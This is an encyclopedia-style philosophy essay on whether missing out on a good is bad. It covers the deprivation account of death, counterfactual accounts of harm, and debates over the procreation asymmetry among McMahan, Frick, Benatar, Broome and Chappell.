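# Is missing out on something good bad? Unrealised goods, deprivation and the procreation asymmetry

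## What it means to miss out on a good

A missed good, or unrealised good, is something good that could have existed, or that someone could have enjoyed, but that never came about, such as a holiday that fell through, a friendship that never formed, or a life that never began. Moral philosophers disagree about whether the absence of such a good is itself bad, and in particular about whether it can be bad when nobody exists to go without it. The question bears on the ethics of death and of giving, but philosophers have debated it most intensely in population ethics, which deals with bringing people into existence and with how many people there should be.

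### Four cases

A woman who would have had 40 more good years dies at 30. Even apart from any pain in dying and her family's grief, most people think that something bad has happened to her. Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus object that once she is dead, there is no one left for the death to be bad for. Even so, we can identify the person who would have lived those years.

Suppose someone sees a book that a friend would love, means to buy it for him and forgets. The friend never finds out, but his life contains slightly less enjoyment than it might have. If this is bad, it is bad for him. It is less clear whether it is bad, since he is no worse off than he was the day before, and many people would call it a pity at most.

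After thinking it over, a couple decides not to conceive a child who would have been happy. They have no regrets, and the decision makes no difference to anyone else. In the gift example, it was easy to say who missed out but hard to say whether it mattered. Here the missing good is substantial, a whole good life, but there is no child who misses out on it.

Suppose a planet that could hold flourishing people stays empty. This is the couple's case with billions of possible lives, and some people think it is an enormous waste. David Benatar (2012) disagrees in *Every Conceivable Harm*. He is the best-known defender of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. He argues that people are right to be sad about a distant place full of suffering, but that "we need not shed any tears for absent happy people on uninhabited planets".

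In ordinary life, a large loss is usually a loss to someone. But nobody lacks the vast happiness missing from the empty planet, while a friend would have had the forgotten book, which is only a tiny good. If we consider size alone, the empty planet is far worse than the forgotten book, but if we first ask who has lost something, the book may seem worse.

### Four things "bad" can mean

Some of the disagreement arises because "bad" can mean "worse than an alternative". A silver medal is bad in this sense compared with a gold one, though we wouldn't call it a misfortune. The friend's evening without the book is bad in the same weak sense, because an evening with it would have been better.

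People also use "bad" for what falls below zero, meaning what is bad whatever one compares it with. Severe pain is the standard example. The woman's missing 40 years are not bad in this sense, since they contain no pain or any other experience. McMahan (2024) says in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* that death is not an evil in itself, but is bad mainly because it keeps a person from having further goods.

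"Bad for someone" means something different, because something can be good for a person without being a good thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of John, whose health is good for him. If John is a villain, one might still think it a bad thing that he is healthy.

Finally, calling something bad may mean that there is a moral reason to prevent it. Something can be bad in the other senses without there being such a reason. A person who skips a bar of chocolate has a slightly worse afternoon than she could have had, but few people think she has neglected a moral reason.

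Benatar's work shows how easy it is to confuse these senses. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that absence, while the absence of pleasure is "not bad" unless it deprives somebody. A reader could easily take "good" here to mean above zero. Replying to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, Benatar explained that he meant the words comparatively: absent pain is better than the pain would have been, and absent pleasure is not worse than the pleasure would have been. This makes the claim about pleasure much more contestable than it first appears. Nearly everybody can agree that an empty planet is not below zero, because nothing on it suffers, but the two sides dispute whether it is worse than the same planet full of happy people.

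### Value for someone and value for no one

A thing has intrinsic value if it is good in itself or for its own sake, and extrinsic value if its goodness comes from something else. We can tell them apart by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs may be good because it brings them pleasure. At some point the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing has intrinsic value.

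Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, calls the intrinsically good states in a life its "goods" and the intrinsically bad ones its "bads". In this literature, a life is happy if its goods outweigh its bads and miserable if the reverse is true. Using these terms doesn't commit anyone to a particular theory of what makes a life go well, so someone who thinks that knowledge or friendship matters more than cheerfulness can use them too.

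McMahan then distinguishes three ways in which a thing can have value. Something has personal value (his term is "individual-affecting") when it is better or worse for an individual than an alternative. This value is comparative by definition, so if having a good is better for the friend, not having it is worse for him. The forgotten book is a case of this, and so is the early death, unless the Epicureans are right.

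Noncomparative value is harder to grasp. Suppose the couple had conceived the child after all. Her life would have been good for her, and she would have been an identifiable person. But McMahan argues that it would not have been better for her than never existing, because nothing can be good or bad, or better or worse, for someone who never exists. Similarly, a miserable child's existence is bad for her, but not worse for her than never existing.

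Impersonal value makes the world better or worse, whether or not anything is better or worse for anyone. Much of it accompanies personal value, since a person's suffering is bad for him and also makes the world worse. McMahan's examples of impersonal value without personal value include the diversity of species, which might matter even if no animal were better off for it, and equality, which one could increase by making the best-off people worse off without helping anyone. Impersonal value is always comparative, so if a thing is impersonally good, the world is worse without it, other things being equal.

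In the couple's case, nobody exists for whom their decision was worse, so there is no personal loss. The noncomparative good that the child would have had never occurs, and there is no one who lacks it. If something bad has still happened, it must be impersonally bad, unless McMahan is wrong that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Some philosophers reject that premise, for instance by giving never existing a value of zero and comparing a life with it.

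The same reasoning applies to misery. Suppose the couple knew that any child of theirs would live in constant agony, and so had none. Almost everyone thinks they acted on a strong moral reason, yet no one exists who is better off for their restraint. McMahan concludes that this reason must be impersonal too, which is awkward for anyone who wants to treat the happy child and the miserable child differently.

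### The procreation asymmetry

Most people want to treat them differently. The procreation asymmetry is the claim that there is moral reason not to create a miserable person but no moral reason to create a person just because they would be happy. Prospective parents may have other reasons to have a child, such as an older child's wish for a sibling, and the asymmetry is compatible with those reasons.

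Johann Frick's dissertation *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends the asymmetry and separates two forms of it. According to the reasons form, which he calls normative, people have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably be miserable, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would foreseeably be happy. According to the value form, which he calls evaluative, creating a miserable life makes the world go worse, but creating a happy life does not make it go better, all else equal.

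Someone can accept the reasons form without the value form. McMahan points out that people who see no reason to create happy people may think either that doing so makes nothing better, or that it makes things better but nobody has a reason to bring about this kind of improvement. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, holds a view of the second kind, on which there are moral reasons to prevent the bad but none to promote the good. Frick defends both forms and derives the claim about value from the claim about reasons. Consequentialists, who hold that what people ought to do depends on how good the results are, would instead expect the claim about reasons to follow from the claim about value.

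The idea entered modern philosophy with Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Narveson was answering the stock objection that utilitarianism, the theory that morality aims at the greatest happiness, would require people to have as many children as they could, so long as the children's happiness exceeded their misery. Narveson replied that the classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, which means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. This does not require anyone to create more people.

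Narveson illustrated the mistake with an imaginary country, Fervia. Its king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise sharply, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the kingdom. The average does go up, but no existing Fervian is any happier, and the king has cheated by changing who counts as a Fervian. Narveson argued that having a happy child raises the general happiness in the same empty sense. The existing population is as happy as before, and the child is not happier than he used to be, because he did not exist before.

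This seems to excuse creating miserable children as well, but Narveson argued that it does not. He thought that utilitarians have a duty to relieve and prevent suffering, and, in a step he admitted would seem peculiar, he held that breaking a duty requires a real person whom somebody has failed. If Jones has no son, it is false that Jones is failing to make his son happy. But if the Smiths knowingly have a child with a painful hereditary disease, there is a child who suffers and whose suffering they could have prevented. So the childless couple breaks no duty, but the Smiths do. Narveson also concluded that a universe with people in it is not as such morally better than a universe with none. He later summarised his view in a slogan, that utilitarianism commits one to making people happy and not to making happy people.

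McMahan (1981) named "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review essay that attributed it to both Narveson and common sense. His wording was looser than the current one, since it allowed that the happiness of a possible life might provide "no (or only a relatively weak)" reason to create it. McMahan also doubted that Narveson could hold both halves of the Asymmetry. If conceiving a child never affects that child for better or worse, this explains why there is no reason to create a happy child, but it removes the obvious explanation of why one should not create a miserable one.

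Common sense holds that people may have happy children but need not. Every life contains some pain, so if pain counted against creating a person and happiness counted for nothing, having any child would need an excuse. McMahan observed in 2009 that, on the common-sense view, the happiness in a possible life must therefore be able to cancel the pain in it, while giving no reason to create the life however far it exceeds the pain. He found this "strikingly ad hoc" and admitted that he could not explain it. By 2024 he had given up the claim that happiness gives no reason to create a life. He now believes that there is a moral reason to create happy people, though it is weaker than the reason to benefit people who exist anyway, and much weaker than the reason not to create miserable people. Frick's defence of the asymmetry has not settled the matter either. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's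 Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think it more plausible than earlier attempts, but note how hard it has been to find an adequate defence of a view so popular among non-utilitarians.

### One intuition, two uses

Both sides of this dispute appeal to the thought that missing out is bad. Critics of the asymmetry begin with the woman who dies at 30, whose death is bad because of the good years she never has. The couple's decision, they argue, means that even more good years never happen. Failing to create a happy person therefore also loses a good, and it seems arbitrary to care about one loss but not the other. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Richard Yetter Chappell takes the critics' side, arguing that there is no fundamental asymmetry and that there is moral reason to bring good lives into existence.

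Defenders of the asymmetry argue that the same woman's death is bad because she misses out, and that where nobody misses out there is nothing to mourn. They can cite ordinary practice in support. The philosopher John Broome, whom Frick quotes, observed that people judging the value of safer roads count the lives saved and routinely ignore the well-being of all the descendants the survivors will have, although that total is usually far larger. Broome argued against the asymmetry for almost fifteen years and admitted that he still felt drawn to it.

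Everyday cases can't settle which of these readings is right, because they fit both equally well. When somebody loses a job, a friend or 40 years of life, a good is absent and there is a person who misses out on it. The readings differ only in cases like the unconceived child and the empty planet, and people are least sure about those cases.

This disagreement has led to four views. The impersonal view is that a missed good makes things worse even if nobody is there to miss it, so the empty planet is a loss. The deprivation view, which Benatar holds, is that a missed good is bad only if its absence deprives someone. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick, 2020) develops the conditional-reasons view, which is that people's reasons to give others good things depend on those others existing, and so are never reasons to create them. The minimalist view is that only bads such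 as suffering or frustrated desires matter in themselves, so the absence of a good is never bad in itself. It draws on theories of the kind described in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In these theories, happiness is the absence of cravings and other disturbances, and untroubled contentment is at least as good as intense pleasure.

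## Missed goods in the life of someone who exists: early death and gifts never given

People who disagree about the unconceived child usually agree about the woman who dies at 30, because she exists and the missing years would have been hers. But philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years over whether a death like hers is bad for the person who dies. The forgotten book raises a further problem, because hardly anyone doubts that the friend would have been better off with it, yet it seems absurd to say that the person who forgot it harmed him.

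### Why death might be nothing to us

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus urged his reader to get used to the belief that death is nothing to us. He reasoned that good and evil require awareness, and death ends all awareness. Death is nothing to the living, because it has not yet come, or to the dead, because "when death is come, we are not". He also thought it foolish to dread death, since something that causes no distress when it comes gives us no good reason to be distressed beforehand.

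*Good to Die*, a modern paper in the Epicurean tradition, grants that the death of a great scientist might be bad for the world even if nobody grieved. The dispute is only about whether the person who dies is worse off.

John Broome (2012), in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, finds two steps in the Epicurean argument that death does not harm us. The first is that there is no time at which a person suffers the harm of death, since before it she is unharmed and after it she does not exist. The second is that an event can harm someone only if it harms her at some time. Broome accepts the first step and rejects the second. He allows that Epicurus may have meant only that we should not mind dying, which could be true even if dying harms us.

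### The deprivation account

The usual reply to Epicurus is the deprivation account, on which death is bad for a person when and because it deprives her of good life she would otherwise have had. Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970), its classic statement, locates the evil of death in what it takes away, as McMahan does. Most people would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying 20 years later without waking. They also would not think it a misfortune for someone to spend 300 years frozen and then resume her life where she left off. So people who object to death do not object to long stretches of non-existence as such. Shakespeare has been dead much longer than Proust, but he has not suffered more of the evil of death.

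One objection is that an absence cannot be bad for someone who never minds it. Nagel answered with the case of an intelligent adult who is reduced by a brain injury to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his remaining wants, so he is not unhappy, and a real infant in the same condition would deserve no pity. Yet most people think he has suffered a terrible misfortune, and we can see why only by comparing him with the person he was and the person he could have been.

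The example shows that a missed good can be bad for someone who doesn't notice it. It gives less support to the same claim about the forgotten book, because the injured man had his abilities before he lost them, while the friend never had the book. Nagel also mentioned a man whose friends betray him behind his back, but those friends do something objectionable to him, which may explain our reaction without any appeal to missed goods.

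### Working out the loss

On Broome's version of the account, the badness of a death for the person who dies is the goodness of the longer life she would have led minus the goodness of the life she actually led. Suppose each of the woman's 30 years was worth 10 units to her, and each of the 40 missing years would have been worth 10 as well. If the goodness of a life is the sum of the goodness of its years, her actual life was worth 300 and the longer life would have been worth 700, so her loss is 400.

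By the same subtraction, a death can be a benefit. If the 40 missing years would each have been worth −5, the longer life would have totalled 100, so dying at 30 left her 200 better off. The result also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a car killed her at 30 but an undetected illness would have killed her at 35, the accident deprived her of only five years, or 50 units.

How the years combine into the goodness of a life also matters. Broome sets out several possibilities and doesn't choose between them. If a life is as good as its average year, the woman loses nothing by missing 40 years that would have been just like the first 30. If the missing years would have been worth 8 each, which is still good, living them would have lowered her average from 10 to about 8.9, so on this theory her early death was good for her. Few people will accept that, which is a reason to think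 that the quantity of good in a life matters as well as its quality. Other theories give more weight to later years, so that an improving life is better than a declining one with the same total. Some economists and public health analysts instead give later years less weight.

Broome also rejects the idea that a person who dies loses everything. Admiral Nelson lost his right arm in the attack on Santa Cruz de Tenerife, because he had it before the attack and lacked it afterwards. He did not lose his left arm by dying at Trafalgar, because after the battle there was no Nelson to lack it. Death therefore can't cause a loss in the ordinary sense of having less than before. The woman loses only the finite difference between two whole lives.

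### A loss without a date

The subtraction also answers the Epicurean worry about time. Broome compares death with cutting the last chapter from a book before publication. The book is 6,000 words shorter than it would have been, but no remaining page has lost a word. Similarly, a life can contain less good than it would have, even though the person is not worse off at any moment of it. Broome adds that even if Epicurus was right that all good and evil consists in sensation, the shorter life is worse because the longer one would have contained more good sensations.

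Ben Bradley (2009), in *Well-being and death*, argues that death harms its victim at the later times when she would have been living well. On this view, the woman's death is bad for her between the ages of 30 and 70. At 50, for instance, she would have had a good year, but her actual welfare level is zero.

In a review of the book, Steven Luper (2009) objects that the dead have no welfare level at all, just as the number five has no temperature rather than a temperature of zero. Bradley argues for a level of zero using the case of Kris, who is about to be hit by an anvil and does not care whether it kills him at once or leaves him in a coma for ten years before he dies. Bradley thinks Kris's indifference makes sense only if he has the same welfare level in both futures. Luper replies that it makes sense as long as the ten years contain no good or evil for Kris either way, as they would for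 a shoe, which has no welfare. Philosophers also dispute whether people who never exist have a welfare level. The woman's case does not depend on these disputes, because we can compare her two possible lives without assigning her any level after her death.

Nagel thought that a loss must have a subject, even if it has no date. We can locate the woman in space and time, so the misfortune can be hers. Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for him or for the world, but Nagel denied that it was a misfortune for the children he never had. Broome is less sure that a subject is needed. One argument says that death is harmless because there is no time when it harms anyone. Broome compares this with the argument that a couple do nothing bad in declining to have a child because they harm no one. He thinks both arguments fail for the same reason. The world without the child may be impersonally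 worse, just as a book can be shorter without any page losing words.

The analogy shows that such a loss is possible, but not that there is one. We already know that a book's length is the sum of the words on its pages, whereas people who disagree about the couple disagree partly about whether the goodness of a world is the sum of the goodness of the lives in it. In the woman's case, we can also appeal to the fact that both lives would have been hers.

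### Which missed years count

Some missed goods seem not to be misfortunes, even for someone who exists. Nagel observed that people regard Keats's death at 24 as tragic but not Tolstoy's at 82. Both lost something, and Keats lost more. But blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and a limit that is normal for a species may be no misfortune for its members. If so, it is not bad for the woman that she did not live to 300, however good the extra centuries would have been.

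Nagel was not satisfied with this limit. Seen from outside, a human life has a natural span of about 100 years. But from the inside, he wrote, a person's future seems open-ended, and any death cancels goods that she could have gone on having. He left open the possibility that "a bad end is in store for us all". He believed that missing a possible good stops being a misfortune once the possibility is remote enough, but he did not say how remote.

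Comparing a life with its nearest alternative gives a partial answer. Without the accident, the woman would probably have lived to about 70, so that is the life to compare with her actual one. Broome points out that practical decisions don't require even this much precision. A patient choosing between aggressive and palliative treatment needs to compare the likely lives that follow from each option, weighted by their probabilities, but doesn't need to settle what would have happened otherwise.

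### The time before birth

The Roman poet Lucretius defended the Epicurean view by comparing the time after death to the time before birth. Nobody is troubled by the eternity before their own birth, he argued, so it makes no sense to be troubled by its mirror image after death. This is a serious problem for the deprivation account. If the woman had been born ten years earlier and had still died on the same day, she would have had ten more good years, worth 100 units by the earlier reckoning. Her late birth seems to have deprived her of those years just as her early death deprived her of others, yet no one grieves over a late birth.

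Nagel replied that she could not have had the years before her birth. If she had not died at 30, she would have gone on living, but anyone born much earlier than she was would have been a different person. So her death deprives her of some life, but the timing of her birth does not. This applies to most births, but probably not all. If a clinic freezes an embryo for ten years before implanting it, the same person could presumably have been born ten years sooner. Someone born earlier would normally die earlier too, and so gain no extra years, unless the death was an accident that would have happened on the same date whatever their age.

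John Martin Fischer, at first with Anthony Brueckner, has defended a different answer since 1986. According to Travis Timmerman's *Is Temporal Bias Key to Justifying Fischer's Asymmetry?* (2023), this answer starts from the claim that death is bad for a person when it deprives her of pleasant experiences that she can rationally care about having. A late birth may also deprive her of pleasant experiences, but Fischer thinks it is not rational for her to care about having had them, so the late birth isn't bad for her.

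He supports this with a thought experiment about a hospital patient. She wakes up and learns that she either took a drug yesterday that gave her an hour of intense pleasure, which she has forgotten, or will take it tomorrow. Most people in her position would hope the pleasure is still to come. Fischer then argues that this preference for future goods is rational. Evolution favoured creatures that care especially about the future, because they notice coming opportunities and dangers sooner, and people with the bias tend to have more good experiences as a result. He thinks it would be too hard to switch the bias off in cases where it makes no difference.

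Fred Feldman, a prominent defender of the deprivation account, argues that Fischer's principle does not solve the problem on any interpretation. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), the principle could refer to caring about specific experiences or about good experiences in general. On the specific reading, it gives the wrong result whenever death takes away goods that the person did not foresee. Had she lived, the woman might have met someone at 34 and been happy with him for decades, but she can't have cared about that particular relationship before she died. Fischer prefers the general reading, on which she only has to care about having good experiences of some kind after the date of her death.

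Timmerman criticises the evolutionary argument. What evolution favours need not be good for the individual. Male praying mantises, for example, mate and then die. He grants that a bias towards the future may often be useful, but usefulness does not make it correct. If someone could win money by believing something false about an American president, it might be prudent for her to have herself hypnotised into believing it, but she would still have no evidence for it. Timmerman also notes that Fischer's defence depends on our being unable to adjust our attitudes case by case, so more sophisticated creatures who could do this might have no excuse for the bias.

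Timmerman thinks that missing years by being born late can be just as bad for someone as missing them by dying early. He still thinks people should focus on the future when deciding what to do, because the future is what they can affect. If he is right, some real losses are pointless to dwell on, and the absence of mourning is weak evidence that nothing has been lost. Benatar's remark that we need shed no tears for absent happy people on uninhabited planets may therefore be good advice even if the planets' emptiness is a loss. The cases differ, though, because someone born late exists to have missed something.

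### Batman's golf clubs

The comparison behind the deprivation account can also be used as a general theory of harm. On this theory, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred. In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Erik Carlson (2018) calls it probably the most widely held account of harm. He considers it a virtue of the account that, unlike many of its rivals, it can explain how death harms people.

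Its implications for gifts are harder to accept. In Bradley's Golf Clubs case, Batman buys some golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not decided to keep the clubs, so on this view the decision harmed him. Bradley, who defends the deprivation account of death, thinks this result implausible. Nathan Hanna's *Harm* (2015) quotes his objection that "merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person". The view also implies that the person who forgot to buy the book harmed his friend by forgetting.

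Two variants sharpen the objection by having Robin miss out on the same clubs in different ways. In Robin's Clubs+, Batman tries out the clubs before giving them to Robin, finds that they feel much better than his own, and keeps them. In Joker's Removal, Batman has already left the clubs on Robin's porch, and the Joker takes them just before Robin opens the door. Most people think that the Joker acts wrongly and Batman does not. The counterfactual account rules out the obvious explanation, that only the Joker harms Robin, because Robin would otherwise have had the clubs in both cases.

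Hanna defends the verdict that Batman harms Robin in Golf Clubs. He argues that the Joker's intervention harms Robin because it stops Robin from getting something good. But the Joker does this only by getting Batman to change his mind, so if that effect makes the intervention harmful, it must make Batman's change of mind harmful too. Hanna thinks the harm is slight. He suggests that people resist calling it harm partly because they tend to reserve the word for wrongdoing, although a falling boulder harms its victim as much as a person who pushes it onto him does.

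Hanna also points out that, on this account, a missed benefit is a harm only if there was an event without which the person would have been better off. Suppose Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Had he not made that decision, he might have remained undecided, and Robin would still have had no Batmobile. This requirement keeps the account from implying that there are endless harms, but the resulting distinction is odd. A person who planned to buy the book and forgot may have harmed his friend, while someone who never thought of buying it has not, even though the friend's evening is the same either way.

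### Three attempts to save the account

One repair relies on the difference between making something happen and allowing it. On this proposal, an event harms someone only if it makes his well-being what it is and he would have been better off without it. The Joker makes Robin worse off by taking the clubs, whereas Batman only allows him to go on as before. *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) discusses a problem case called More Golf, in which Batman has two sets of clubs, one superb and one very good, and gives Robin the very good set. Otherwise, he would have given Robin the superb one. His gift makes Robin's life much better, but it also makes Robin's well-being lower than it would otherwise have been, so the proposal classes it as a harm. Yet keeping both sets might count as harmless, which is absurd.

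Justin Klocksiem's *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) keeps the original account but separates the existence of harm from responsibility for it. Klocksiem argues that Robin suffers a harm, but it does not follow that Batman harms him. Batman would harm Robin only if he played a significant causal part in bringing about something harmful to Robin in its own right, or breached a moral obligation towards him. Batman's part is passive, and he has no obligation to hand over the clubs.

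Carlson and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two claims. Just as someone who performs a kick kicks, Batman does harm to Robin if he does something that is a harm to Robin. They add that Klocksiem needs to find an event that is harmful to Robin in its own right and that the decision to keep the clubs can lead to. The only good candidates are negative events, such as Robin's not being as happy as he would have been. But if there are such events, people suffer harm whenever they miss a benefit, and almost always when they receive one too, since someone who gets 50 dollars also undergoes the event of not getting 1,000.

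Neil Feit's *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017) accepts what others try to deny, that the disputed cases are real cases of harm. Feit argues that the harm is preventive, since Batman's decision prevents Robin from having something good. This implies that harm matters less than people tend to suppose, and Feit defends the view by giving harm a more limited role in moral theory. Anna Folland's *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails.

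### Can harm still matter?

Carlson also argues that, whatever harm is, people have reason to choose an action that would benefit them over one that would not. He describes a game of darts in which this fails on the counterfactual account. You can throw at either of two boards. Hitting the first wins 1,000 dollars, and hitting the thin ring around it, which you are not skilled enough to do on purpose, wins 1,200. Hitting the second board wins 100 dollars, and a miss wins nothing. Suppose that if you hit the first board, you would otherwise have hit the ring, and that if you hit the second, you would otherwise have missed. On the counterfactual account, hitting the first board would harm you and hitting the second would benefit you, yet you have no reason to prefer the second.

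One might compare each action with the best available alternative, so that only the best option counts as a benefit. Carlson agrees that this gives the right answer for the darts, but it covers only actions, and the same problem arises for events that nobody chooses. Imagine a machine that tosses one of two coins. With the first coin, you win 2,000 dollars for heads and 1,000 for tails. With the second, you lose 2,000 for heads and 1,000 for tails. Tails on the first coin harms you, because you would otherwise have won more, and tails on the second benefits you, because you would otherwise have lost more. Yet anyone would prefer the first result to the second.

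Feit replies that a single event may count as a benefit while belonging to a group of events that together do harm, and that this explains why such cases seem paradoxical. In another paper, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg answer that in some cases no such group exists, and that where one does, it doesn't help. If pressing one button leaves you well off and pressing another leaves you badly off, it remains strange to call the first press harmful and the second beneficial, whatever groups of events they belong to.

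Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for the counterfactual account. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, proposes that harm consists either in losing well-being that one had or in being in a bad condition. On this view Robin is not harmed by not getting the golf clubs, which is the expected answer, since he has lost no well-being he had and is not badly off. But Broome's point about Nelson makes death a difficulty for the view, because the dead have no later condition to compare with their earlier one. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that the counterfactual account and its main rival, on which an event harms people by causing them to be in a bad state, are both probably false. But Feit defends and extends the counterfactual account in the book *Bad things* (2023).

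### Worse off, harmed and wronged

None of the critics denies that Robin would have been better off with the clubs. They disagree about whether this amounts to harm, and about what reasons it gives anyone. Carlson's darts example shows why the comparison alone can't settle those questions. Winning 1,000 dollars is worse than winning 1,200, but a player who wins 1,000 has done as well as she could have aimed to. Something better could nearly always have happened, and a person can be worse off than that and still do very well.

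It is harder to say when missing out on a good counts as being harmed. The early death is the strongest case, because the loss is enormous and of a kind people ordinarily hope to avoid. Hanna notes that a defender of the counterfactual account could require a minimum loss before an event counts as harmful. That would exclude the golf clubs and the forgotten book, but not a case where Batman decides against giving Robin a fortune. Hanna thinks Robin suffers a large harm in that case, but denies that Batman must therefore have a strong reason to give him the money, since he thinks how large a harm is and how strongly it counts morally are different questions.

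Whether someone has been wronged depends on more than what they missed out on. If the woman dies of an illness that nobody could have prevented, she loses 40 years of life, but no one has wronged her. Someone who steals a sick person's medicine wrongs her by preventing a benefit, because she had a claim to the medicine. Robin had no claim to the clubs when Batman was only planning to give them to him. If Batman had promised them, Robin would be missing the same clubs, but he would have grounds for complaint.

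## The view that every missed good makes things worse, even if no one misses it

Robin, the forgetful person's friend and the woman who dies at 30 all exist, so in each case somebody misses out. On the impersonal view, the world is worse without a good thing even if its absence deprives nobody. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, applies this to new people. On this view, having a child with a good life is good in itself, apart from anything the child does for others, and how good it is depends on how much better the life is than a neutral one. The couple who decide against having a happy child therefore leave the world worse than they could have made it.

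Few people find this view obvious, but one of the best arguments for it starts from a claim nearly everyone accepts, that it is permissible to have ordinary children.

### What the good things in a life do

Most people think a couple may have a child if they can foresee that its life would contain 60 units of good and 40 of bad, but should not if it would contain 40 of good and 60 of bad. As McMahan observed, the common-sense view requires that the goods in the first life make up for its bads.

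Goods have what McMahan calls a cancelling function when they make up for the bads in a life, so that the bads no longer count against creating it. Goods also have a reason-giving function if they count in favour of creating the life. For people who already exist, goods have both functions. A holiday can make up for a miserable flight, and the fact that a friend would enjoy the holiday is a reason to help him go.

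In the first child's life, 40 units of good cancel the 40 units of bad, leaving 20. On the procreation asymmetry, these 20 units give no reason to create the life, and neither would the remaining 560 if the life contained 600 units of good. On the impersonal view, whatever good is left over is a reason to create the life. This table compares four ways of counting goods, using half strength as an arbitrary example of a discount.

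| How goods count in creating a person | Life with 60 good, 40 bad | Life with 40 good, 60 bad |
|---|---|---|
| They neither cancel bads nor give reasons | 40 against | 60 against |
| They cancel bads but give no reasons (the asymmetry) | No reason either way | 20 against |
| They cancel bads and give reasons at half strength | 10 in favour | 20 against |
| They cancel bads and give reasons at full strength | 20 in favour | 20 against |

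One could avoid splitting the two functions by denying that goods have either, which is where McMahan thinks Benatar's antinatalism leads. *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (McMahan 2013) tests this view with a case in which you can give birth control to only one of two couples. Any child of the first couple would live for about two years in unremitting pain. The second couple's child would very probably live happily for more than 80 years, but that life would contain slightly more pain in total. If goods don't cancel pains, only the total amount of pain matters, so you should give the birth control to the second couple and let the first couple's child be born. McMahan doubts that even Benatar could accept this.

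Showing that goods also give reasons takes a further argument. Suppose that a new person will exist whatever you do, and that you can determine, without any sacrifice, whether it will be someone who lives for 80 good years or someone else who lives for 60 equally good years. Most people think there is a reason to choose the longer life. But the goods in the 60-year life already outweigh its bads, so the extra 20 years are not needed to cancel anything and can make a difference only by giving a reason.

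Defenders of the asymmetry can reply that this reason applies only if someone is going to exist anyway. But suppose nobody has to come into existence, and you decide on a whim to create someone. On the common view, your decision gives you a reason to create the person who would live to 80, which you didn't have before. McMahan finds it puzzling that a whim could create such a reason. Jonathan Glover pointed out that a policy of picking the best apples doesn't commit anyone to picking as many as possible. McMahan agrees, because apples are useful only up to a point, but he argues that someone with no reason to pick apples would have no reason to pick better ones.

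This step conflicts with the conditional-reasons view, on which some reasons depend on a person's existing. Without such an account, the asymmetry does not explain why goods that can make up for decades of suffering should otherwise count for nothing. McMahan wondered whether it is coherent to separate these two functions of goods, making up for suffering and counting in their own right, but he could not see how to make sense of the asymmetry without doing so.

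### Awesome lives and the apple

Chappell argues directly that it is intrinsically good or desirable for awesome lives to come to exist, a thesis he calls Awesome Lives. He defines an awesome life as one of very high quality, by whatever standard the reader thinks matters. He finds it highly plausible that a world full of such lives is better than a world without them.

He suspects that people reject the thesis mainly because they fear it would oblige them to have children. But something can be good without being a duty. Most people think the welfare of the global poor has value, but they also think morality can't demand that they give almost everything they have to improve it.

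Chappell thinks that the same explanation applies to having children. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney, and the parents must then either raise the child or give it up for adoption. Even people who wouldn't find this a burden are not obliged to do it, because they have a right to decide about their own bodies and the central projects of their lives. It ordinarily takes little sacrifice to avoid having a miserable child, since no minimally decent person wants one. This explains why people may decline to have a happy child but must not knowingly have a miserable one, without implying that the happy life has no value.

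To test the explanation, Chappell removes the burden. In his case A Distant Realm, a colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in a distant and otherwise inaccessible place unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have a good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong, because skipping an apple is such a small sacrifice. He has the colony appear unless you prevent it to make the comparison with miserable lives fair. People avoid creating miserable lives by refraining from something, so in his case they also secure the happy lives by refraining.

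However, the colony is already on its way, so eating the apple may seem like interference. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a case in which Eve will exist only if you press a button. She would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, without making anyone else better or worse off. Pummer observes that Eve could have no complaint if you left the button alone, because she would never exist. The colonists would have no complaint either if you ate the apple. Anyone who thinks that eating it is wrong must therefore accept that there can be a moral reason even when nobody could complain if you ignored it. Someone who finds such a reason compelling with the apple but not with the button may be reacting to the interference.

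Chappell's explanation is also hard to test against real decisions. He thinks people are free to decide whether to have children even when it would be no burden, so he and a defender of the asymmetry will agree about what almost every actual couple may do. His case for the value of missed lives therefore rests largely on how people react to imaginary choices like the one about the apple.

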